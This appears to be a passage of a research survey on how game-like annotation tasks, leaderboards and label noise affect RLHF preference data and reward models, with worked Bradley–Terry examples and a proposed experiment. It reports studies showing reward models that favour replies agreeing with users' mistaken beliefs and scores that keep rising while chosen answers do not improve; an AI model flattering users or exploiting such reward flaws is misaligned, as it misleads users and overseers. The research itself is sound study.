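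No joke is objectively correct, so the researchers had no check items and filtered rounds by time instead. They dropped rounds that lasted less than ten seconds or more than two minutes, as well as rounds that the player had skipped, which left 107,562 rounds, or 72%. Reading ten cards takes time, so most of the very fast answers were probably careless. But a player who laughs at the third card may choose it without reading the other seven, and the filter can drop that round even though the choice may reflect an unusually strong preference.

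Only one person judged each round, so the researchers acknowledge that they could not measure how far players agree about what is funny. Five language models picked the same card as the player in 13% to 18% of rounds. Random choice would match in 10%, and always choosing the card with the best record, regardless of the sentence, would match in about 19%. Nobody can tell how far the models were from human performance without knowing how often a second player would have picked the same card as the first.

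The researchers also began their prompt by telling each model that it was playing Cards Against Humanity. The prompt added that profanity and political incorrectness were acceptable because "It's just a game". All five models still chose cards about politics or identity less often than the human players did. The researchers did not test a prompt without this permission, so the experiment cannot show whether it changed the models' choices.

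### Volunteers with a leaderboard

OpenAssistant added game elements to a task that was openly about training a chatbot. Its volunteers, mostly young men, wrote prompts and replies, rated messages and ranked competing replies by preference (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). The dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Written guidelines explained how to rank replies and asked writers to be polite, helpful, concise and friendly.

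Open Assistant's volunteers earned points for completing tasks, rose through levels and appeared on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Its project page also mentioned plans to send merchandise to the top contributors. Kilcher and colleagues describe the points and leaderboards as one of their main methods of quality control, alongside human moderators.

Many of the points for writing a reply came later and depended on other volunteers, who could raise the writer's score by ranking the reply highly or lower it by marking the reply as spam. Unlike scoring by agreement, which rewards judges for matching each other, this system rewarded writers for pleasing the judges, so a volunteer playing to win would try to write replies that other volunteers liked. Even a wrong answer might earn more than an honest "I don't know" if it was confident and well organised. Treating the task as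 a game would therefore affect the replies first, and the rankings would then show which replies had succeeded.

Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which listed users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received. It helped a small number of moderators find misbehaving users, but because it relied on other users' reactions, it could also draw attention to someone who was merely unpopular.

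A few very active users contributed a large share of the data. The leaderboards may have encouraged this by rewarding volume, although volunteer projects often depend on a few enthusiasts anyway. In a survey of 270 contributors, over 95% were glad they had taken part. The researchers recruited them through the project's chat server, where people who had lost interest were unlikely to see the announcement.

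Kilcher and colleagues used the rankings to train reward models, and then language models. The second step improved results on some benchmarks but not on others, which was less than they had hoped. They suspect this was because the volunteers ranked replies written by people, whereas reward models usually learn from rankings of a model's own outputs. The leaderboards may also have contributed, but all the volunteers worked under the same system, so there is no group without leaderboards for comparison.

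### Why easy check items miss a different reading

An easy check item identifies inattentive annotators, but it doesn't show how attentive annotators interpret the question if every interpretation leads them to the same answer.

GameLabel-10K's check items are better than most, because they require the player to read the prompt. Consider four players with different habits:

| How the player chooses | Right on check items | Choice when both pictures roughly fit the prompt |
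|---|---|---|
| Taps at random | About 50% | Either |
| Picks the better-looking picture and ignores the prompt | About 50% | The better-looking one |
| Picks the closer match to the prompt | Nearly 100% | The closer match |
| Rejects a picture that is obviously wrong, otherwise picks the better-looking one | Nearly 100% | The better-looking one |

The check items can catch the players in the first two rows, but they cannot distinguish the player who looks for the closer match to the prompt from the one who cares about the prompt only when a picture is absurd. Both players are attentive and earn the full reward, but they disagree whenever the plainer picture fits the prompt better. Adding more items of the same kind would not help, because both players would get them right.

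A requester could separate these two players with harder items that set the two readings against each other, such as a dull but accurate picture next to a beautiful one with the wrong number of horses. Suppose players who look for the closer match choose the accurate picture 90% of the time, and players who look for beauty choose it 30% of the time. If the requester shows five such items and keeps everyone who chooses the accurate picture at least three times, 99% of the first group will pass but only 16% of the second. (The percentages of 90 and 30 are invented.)

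This solution works only if the requester has already decided that accuracy is what matters. If the question is "Which image do you prefer?", choosing the beautiful picture is not a mistake. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen penalised people for wrong answers to simple validation tasks, which can be unfair even when the pair seems obvious, because somebody who honestly likes strange pictures could fail by giving their real preference.

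In its documentation, Rapidata advises clients to use only examples with an unambiguous correct answer, and warns that wrong or ambiguous answers will cause the system to reject good annotators and admit bad ones. This advice is sound for catching careless people, but it also rules out pairs where the choice depends on taste or interpretation. The platform gives each person a running score based on questions with known answers, and clients can use it to give some votes more weight. A high score shows that someone gets obvious questions right, but not that they have understood a subtle question as the client intended.

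Most real preference pairs have no obvious winner. In *Agreement Is Not Fidelity*, Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad (2026) reused 23,445 of Rapidata's preference votes on 898 pairs of pictures, about 26 per pair. When they randomly divided each pair's voters into two halves, the halves favoured the same picture only 67.3% of the time. This is roughly the rate one would expect if voters split 61 to 39 on every pair. The disagreement could come from differences in taste, carelessness, or different interpretations of the question, and the votes alone cannot show which.

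It helps to tell annotators which question to answer. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers told 3,603 paid annotators in five countries to follow their individual opinion rather than an external rubric. Some may still have tried to guess what the researchers wanted, but users of the data at least know which question the labels were meant to answer. Users of GameLabel-10K have to choose between two possible questions.

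### Players and paid annotators on the same items

None of these projects gave the same preference pairs to both players and paid annotators, so we don't know whether paid workers would have chosen different pictures than Armchair Commander's players did, or whether paying OpenAssistant's contributors would have changed their rankings.

Rapidata made a similar comparison using 300 questions with right answers (Teikari, 2026, *Rapidata vs. Prolific*). It gave the questions to app users and to workers on Prolific, a platform that pays people by the hour to take part in studies. Each question showed a short text and two pictures, and asked which picture matched the text. Some required people to look carefully, for example to count ducks.

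Prolific's workers answered correctly 98.0% of the time and app users 91.6%, so app users' error rate was about four times as high. The difference may not come from how people saw the task, because the groups also differed in other ways. Prolific's workers had passed identity checks, were paid, and answered 20 questions each in a web app, while the typical app user answered three during a break from something else. App users' answers cost $4 per thousand, compared with $76 for Prolific's.

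Taking the majority of several answers almost removed the difference. Prolific's workers got all 300 questions right with seven answers per question, and app users did so with 23. Teikari, who works for Rapidata, concludes that the company can deliver the same final quality faster and for less money, which seems fair for questions like these.

The conclusion does not apply to preferences, because a majority vote cannot correct a misreading that most people share. If most users read "Which image do you prefer?" as a request to find glitches, collecting more votes will only give a more precise measure of which image has fewer glitches.

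Rapidata or its clients could test this by giving app users and Prolific workers the same pairs of AI pictures. Some people in each group would choose the picture they preferred, and others the more coherent one. If the preference and coherence answers were more alike among app users than among paid workers, that would suggest that app users had been looking for mistakes when asked for their preference. With 500 pairs, two questions per pair and 20 answers per question, the test would cost about $1,600 at the prices Teikari gives, nearly all of it for the paid workers.

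## How a different reading of the task affects a reward model

None of the studies described so far measured how a reward model changes when annotators read the task as a game. But the Bradley–Terry formula shows how much any given difference in their choices would matter, and researchers have trained models on preference labels to which they deliberately added other kinds of errors.

### A worked example

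Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One reply gives the right answer in two dull sentences. The other tells a very funny story about a student and an old takeaway but gets the number of days wrong. In this invented example, 70% of annotators with a work reading choose the accurate reply, compared with 40% of those with a game reading ("game readers" for short).

If 40% of the annotators are game readers, the accurate reply's share of the labels is

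0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.58

If a reward model fits the labels exactly, the gap between the two scores equals the natural logarithm of the odds. The gap is ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 with work readers alone and ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.32 with the mixture. The accurate reply still scores higher, but its lead is more than 60% smaller.

Careless annotators do less damage than annotators who read the task differently. If the same 40% chose at random, half of them would pick the accurate reply, its share of the labels would be 62%, and the score gap would be 0.49. The table gives the accurate reply's share of the labels, with the score gap in brackets.

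| Share of annotators who are not work readers | If they are game readers | If they choose at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% (0.85) | 70% (0.85) |
| 20% | 64% (0.58) | 66% (0.66) |
| 40% | 58% (0.32) | 62% (0.49) |
| Two thirds | 50% (0) | 57% (0.27) |
| 80% | 46% (−0.16) | 54% (0.16) |
| Everyone | 40% (−0.41) | 50% (0) |

Random answers never reverse the ranking, because they move the share towards 50% and it reaches 50% only if everyone answers at random. The entertaining reply ranks first once game readers make up more than two thirds of the pool, since their answers move the share towards 40%.

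A pool with 40% game readers produces the same overall share, 58%, as a pool in which 60% of people answer at random, so a developer can't tell from that figure which problem they have. With the first pool, a developer who suspected carelessness could spend weeks looking for annotators who don't read the replies without finding any.

### Why more labels do not help

With 100 labels from the mixed pool, the 95% range for the accurate reply's share runs from about 48% to 68%. With 10,000 labels, it runs from 57% to 59%. More labels reduce the sampling error, but the estimate approaches 58% rather than the 70% that work readers alone would have given.

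Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same calculation for a different cause. They suggest that stressful working conditions may change what annotators prefer, and they multiply the share of labels produced under those conditions by the size of the change. In the rice example this gives 0.4 × (−0.30) = −0.12, the 12-point drop in the share. The paper contains no experiment to test this hypothesis, but the arithmetic holds whatever causes the change.

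They also show that a shared cause makes the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. A vendor that adds a leaderboard for all its staff on the same day would create such a shared cause.

Majority voting can make the problem worse. If 80% of annotators are game readers, a single label favours the accurate reply 46% of the time, but the majority of 101 labels favours it only about 21% of the time.

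The last stage of RLHF can then turn a small gap in scores into a large difference in behaviour. In the idealised solution that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, training multiplies the odds of one reply over another by exp(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With λ at 0.1, a model that at first wrote either rice reply equally often would choose the accurate one over the funny one 96% of the time after training on labels from a pool with 40% game readers. With 80% game readers, it would do so only 17% of the time, although 46% of the labels favoured accuracy. Real training stops short of this ideal, but the example suggests that the effect of a game reading may be hard to notice in the finished model if it only narrows the gap, and could be very noticeable if it reverses the gap.

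### Random errors in real reward models

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured the effect of random errors by training reward models on HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, after swapping the chosen and rejected replies in 0% to 50% of the pairs. A random answer matches the original label half the time, so swapping 20% of the labels has about the same effect as having 40% of them answered at random.

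Wu found that swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected replies for a small model (86 million parameters), while a larger one (2 billion) needed 33% for the same effect. The Bradley–Terry formula implies a similar effect. If 90% of people prefer the same reply in a pair, the gap is 2.2. Swapping 19% of the labels lowers the share favouring that reply to 75% and the gap to 1.1.

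Accuracy, the share of pairs that the reward model ranks in the right order, hardly changed, falling by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped. This also fits the rice example. Random answers there shrink the gap between the replies but leave the accurate one ahead, and accuracy depends only on which reply is ahead.

Wu then had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt. With half the labels swapped, its picks were no better than random ones, yet the scores it gave them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. A developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement. (Wu judged the picks with a reward model trained on the unswapped labels, so "better" here means better according to that model, not according to people.)

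*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also reports a gradual decline. On one benchmark, a reward model ranked 80% of pairs correctly when a quarter of its training labels were random, 76% when half were, and 72% when three quarters were. Its accuracy fell close to chance, at 53%, only when all the labels were random. Carelessness apparently has to be very common before it ruins a reward model's rankings, though it weakens the scores much sooner.

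It also matters which pairs contain the errors. Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the clearest pairs, which had the largest score gaps, or the closest pairs, which had the smallest. Swapping the clear pairs left most of the signal intact, while swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, 23% of preferences flipped in the first case and 40% in the second. Reading the task as a game would probably also have most of its effect on close pairs, as the wording of a bonus did in the experiment with emotional tweets. But Wu reversed every label on the targeted pairs, which is much harsher than a change of reading that affects some annotators some of the time.

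### Errors that favour one kind of reply

A systematic error isn't always harmful. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested training labels on a graded scale, and found that performance stayed about the same when the ratings were systematically shifted rather than random. If an annotator rates every difference as slightly bigger than it is, no particular kind of reply benefits. Reading the task as a game is more worrying because it would favour replies with a certain feature, such as humour.

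Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) ran the closest experiment to this in *BA-DPO*. They signed each reply in a public dataset with a first name that signalled a gender (woman or man) and a race (Black or white). Sixty simulated annotators then chose between replies based on quality plus a personal bias towards some names. With the average bias, an annotator choosing between two equally good replies would pick the one with the favoured kind of name about 73% of the time.

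Before preference training, a small language model signed with each kind of name about equally often. After direct preference optimization on these labels, it signed with a woman's name 96% of the time and a name that signals a Black person 99% of the time, a much stronger bias than the annotators had shown.

Methods designed to handle disagreement between annotators did little to correct the shift. One of them, Group-DRO, gives extra weight to groups of annotators whose choices the model predicts badly. It removed only 4% to 18% of the shift, because a bias that all the groups share doesn't show up as a difference between them. If nearly every annotator on a gamified platform read the task as a game, there would be few differences between groups for such a method to use.

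Ferrara and colleagues' method estimates how much each annotator favours a feature that the developer names in advance, and allows for this during training. In simulations, it removed 81% to 95% of the shift, but this was a favourable test because the simulated annotators followed the formula that the method assumes. With real labels from 227 annotators who tended to prefer longer replies, it removed about half of the extra length that ordinary training added, and some of that length may have been worth keeping. The method also needs a feature that a program can measure in the reply, which is easy for length but not for "more entertaining than accurate". Any bias that the developer does not name stays in the model.

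In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study a bias that real annotators may well have, a preference for replies that agree with a user's mistaken belief. They prove that if annotators favour agreement over correction, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will also favour agreement, even with unlimited data. The result depends on the average log-odds of annotators choosing agreement, not on the number of pairs that agreement wins.

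That detail matters for game readers. Suppose an entertaining but flawed reply wins nine pairs out of ten by 60% to 40%, but the flaw in the tenth is dangerous and the reply loses by 99% to 1%. The average is

(9 × 0.405 − 4.595) / 10 ≈ −0.09

so the reward model would on average favour accuracy, although the entertaining reply won most of the pairs. A game reading that leaves people alert to dangerous mistakes would therefore do less harm than a count of wins suggests.

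Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As the researchers chose the top-scoring reply from more candidates, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. This supports the account of how a reward model's bias toward agreement affects behaviour, but it doesn't establish that annotators caused the bias in these reward models.

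Even a small bias in the labels may affect a reward model. In the training data that *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined, people chose a reply full of jargon over one without it 54.4% of the time. The paper suggests that reward models can amplify slight preferences like this.

### Would a quality filter catch a game reader?

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a filter for chatbot users who occasionally see two replies to their own question and click on one. They model a user's probability of choosing a given reply as

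P = 1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

Here p is the share of the whole population that would prefer the reply, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who chooses as if by coin toss to 1 for someone who chooses as the population would. A game reader who picks the accurate rice reply 40% of the time, when p is 70%, would need an η of −0.5, which the model doesn't allow. The model can't represent someone who reads both replies carefully but answers a different question.

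The filter might still remove her. Cai and Li estimate attentiveness by taking the two replies from different language models, one stronger than the other, and measuring how often each user picks the stronger model's reply. If careful people pick it 70% of the time, a careful user will choose it about 35 times in 50 comparisons and a random clicker about 25 times. A game reader who picks it 40% of the time will choose it about 20 times and look like one of the least attentive people in the pool. A developer who wants accuracy would be right to drop her labels but wrong to blame inattention, and asking her to slow down wouldn't help.

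If the stronger model is also the funnier one, a game reader may pick its replies 80% of the time, and the filter will instead rate her as highly attentive. The filter also requires an estimate of how often careful people choose the stronger model. Cai and Li suggest that engineers or language experts establish this from a few tens of comparisons. That is wise, because if the estimate came from users who mostly read the task as a game, the work readers would look careless.

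Cai and Li tested the filter on 400 simulated users, who made 50 comparisons each. A reward model supplied the attentive choices, the careless ones were random, and none of the users misread the question. Keeping the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness raised the trained model's win rate against its untrained version by one to six percentage points in all four main comparisons. When both replies came from the same model, the filter had no information for telling attentive users from careless ones, and the win rate stayed at 59%.

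The paper ends by suggesting that platforms could award points or badges for attentive feedback. Users who wanted a badge would have a reason to guess which reply came from the stronger model. Badges might also encourage users to read the task as a game, a reading that the attentiveness formula can't represent.

Other common checks would either do no better or need many samples per annotator. The repeated pairs that Liu and colleagues recommend in *How Humans Help LLMs* would not catch a game reader who picks the same funny story both times. Comparing annotators' choices with an expert's could. If the expert chooses the accurate reply 70% of the time, a work reader will agree with the expert on 58% of such pairs and a game reader on 46%. Telling the two apart would take roughly 135 checks per annotator. This is in line with Liu and colleagues' estimate that even an ideal expert check needs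 100 to 500 samples per person on three of the four datasets they examined.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can apply that meaning consistently, so no test of consistency will reveal the difference. They recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or using differential item functioning, a technique from educational testing. It compares people from different groups who answer most items alike, and looks for items on which the groups still differ. If some annotators read the task as a game, these items might be the pairs in which one reply is funnier and the other more accurate.

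Data from Ghafouri and colleagues also show that filtering out inconsistent annotators can shift the results in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings for prompts, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The less consistent half rated prompts about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. They infer that inconsistency is linked to a more permissive view of harm. Part of the link may be arithmetic, though, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A filter that kept such people would make the data look stricter as well as cleaner, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

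### Error or legitimate preference?

So far the rice example has assumed that the developer wants the accurate reply, but the labels can't justify that assumption. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, under their model, preference labels are enough to determine how far annotators' biases differ from one another, but not their average bias. A developer who knew which labels came from whom could estimate the difference between the two groups in the example, which is 1.25 in log-odds. But the developer couldn't tell from the labels whether the game readers undervalue accuracy or the work readers undervalue humour.

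Someone has to decide what the labels are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can have. In the extension role, they try to choose as the system's designers would. In the evidence role, they help to establish something the designers don't know, such as a fact or what a community thinks. In the authority role, they decide how the system should behave, and their choices count because of whom they represent. Coyne doesn't discuss games, but the distinction helps to identify when reading the task as a game is a mistake.

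| Role | What the label should reflect | When a game reading is an error |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' preference | When the designers would have chosen otherwise |
| Evidence about facts | The truth | When it leads people to miss or ignore mistakes |
| Evidence about preferences | What a population prefers | When that population would not meet the replies in play |
| Authority | A decision by representative people | When they do not realise they are deciding anything |

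Extension is the simplest case. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, whose designers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They chose annotators partly for agreeing with their own judgments. Here, a game reader who prefers the funny rice story is wrong if the designers wanted accuracy, and a work reader who prefers the dull reply is just as wrong if they were building a comedy bot.

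When labels are meant to show what a population prefers, annotators who read the task as a game may sometimes provide better evidence. People who ask a chatbot for a bedtime story want to enjoy it, and a paid annotator trying to guess what the client would approve of may be a poor judge of that. Annotators who read the task as a game would provide poor evidence for a pharmacy's chatbot, whose users have a headache and want to know the dose.

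Another problem is whether a player's choice carries authority over how a chatbot should behave. A player who taps the funnier reply to earn coins has expressed a genuine preference, but she hasn't decided how a chatbot should answer questions about food safety. Coyne also requires the group to be representative, and few gaming communities are.

Coyne points out that the wording of a question can suggest a role to annotators. "Which best fits company policy?" suggests extension, and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" suggests evidence. "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" invites annotators to decide for themselves. If the question is only "Which is better?", annotators have to pick a role, and Coyne warns that the result will be a jumble of attempts to do different things. This could happen even in a paid task with no game elements.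 Coyne suggests that it may partly explain why agreement between annotators is often low, but doesn't test this.

Experts doing serious work can differ just as deeply. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use the same rubric to rate 360 AI replies to messages about mental health. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a reliability scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is the usual minimum acceptable score. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they described different but coherent outlooks that variously stressed safety, keeping the person engaged, and cultural context. Three people are too few to show how common each outlook is. But the result suggests that even if a dataset excluded every annotator who treated the task as a game, those who treated it as work would still read it in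 different ways.

If both readings are legitimate, a developer can keep them separate instead of averaging them. In their statistical survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues list alternatives such as a separate reward for each subgroup or user. Coyne would instead divide the task by the quality being judged, with annotators usually serving as evidence for factual accuracy and as extension for style. In the rice example, one group of annotators would check the number of days and another would judge the writing, so nobody would have to weigh a wrong number against a good joke.

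### A test with real annotators

The experiment proposed earlier, which randomly and independently varies the task's description (game or job) and the scoring, could also measure how much reading the task as a game changes a reward model. All annotators would come from one pool, answer the same neutral invitation and see the same pairs. The scored groups would get points with no cash value instead of a cash bonus for matching the majority, so all annotators would earn the same amount per pair.

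About half of the pairs should contain one more accurate reply and one more entertaining reply, like the rice replies, and the rest should be ordinary pairs. If the game description changes choices only on the pairs with a funny reply, people probably applied a different standard. If it brings choices closer to an even split on all pairs, they were probably careless.

After the last pair, the researchers would ask everyone "What were you judging?" and "Who will use your answers?" Someone who doesn't know which introduction each person saw would then sort the answers. Asking people why they made a single choice would be less useful. Wu had 50 people compare AI replies and then explain their choices, but on a fifth of the trials the page showed the rejected reply as the chosen one. They noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps, and some praised the reply they had just rejected. People may give better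 answers about the task as a whole, but the researchers should still check those answers against each person's choices on the funny pairs.

A fairly small difference would be worth detecting. If 60% of people choose the accurate reply when they think the task is a job and 55% do when they think it is a game, the score gap falls from 0.41 to 0.20, about half. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the number of independent labels needed under each description is

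7.85 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

If each person labels 20 pairs and the correlation between their labels is 0.1, the number of labels needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 4,440 labels from 222 people. The correlation is a guess, so a pilot study should estimate it. At 0.3, the experiment would need about 10,250 labels from 513 people under each description. Asking each person for fewer labels reduces the total but requires more people. With five labels each and a correlation of 0.1, the experiment would need about 2,140 labels from nearly 430 people.

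Half of the people given each description would see points, so the same annotators can also show the average effect of the scoring. Testing whether scoring strengthens the effect of the game description is much harder. With 20 labels per person, detecting a five-point change in that effect would take about 8,900 labels in each of the four groups.

The researchers would then train two reward models from the same language model, one on the labels from the game description and the other on those from the job description. Both would score new pairs. The researchers should compare the score gaps as well as the accuracy, since Wu found that a large change can fail to show up in accuracy. Two reward models will differ somewhat even if the task is the same. To see by how much, the researchers could randomly split the people who saw the job description into two halves and train a model on each half's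 labels. They would need to compare models trained on equal numbers of labels. If the game and job models differed no more than the models from the two halves did, the description would have had no detectable effect on the reward model, even if it had changed some of the labels.
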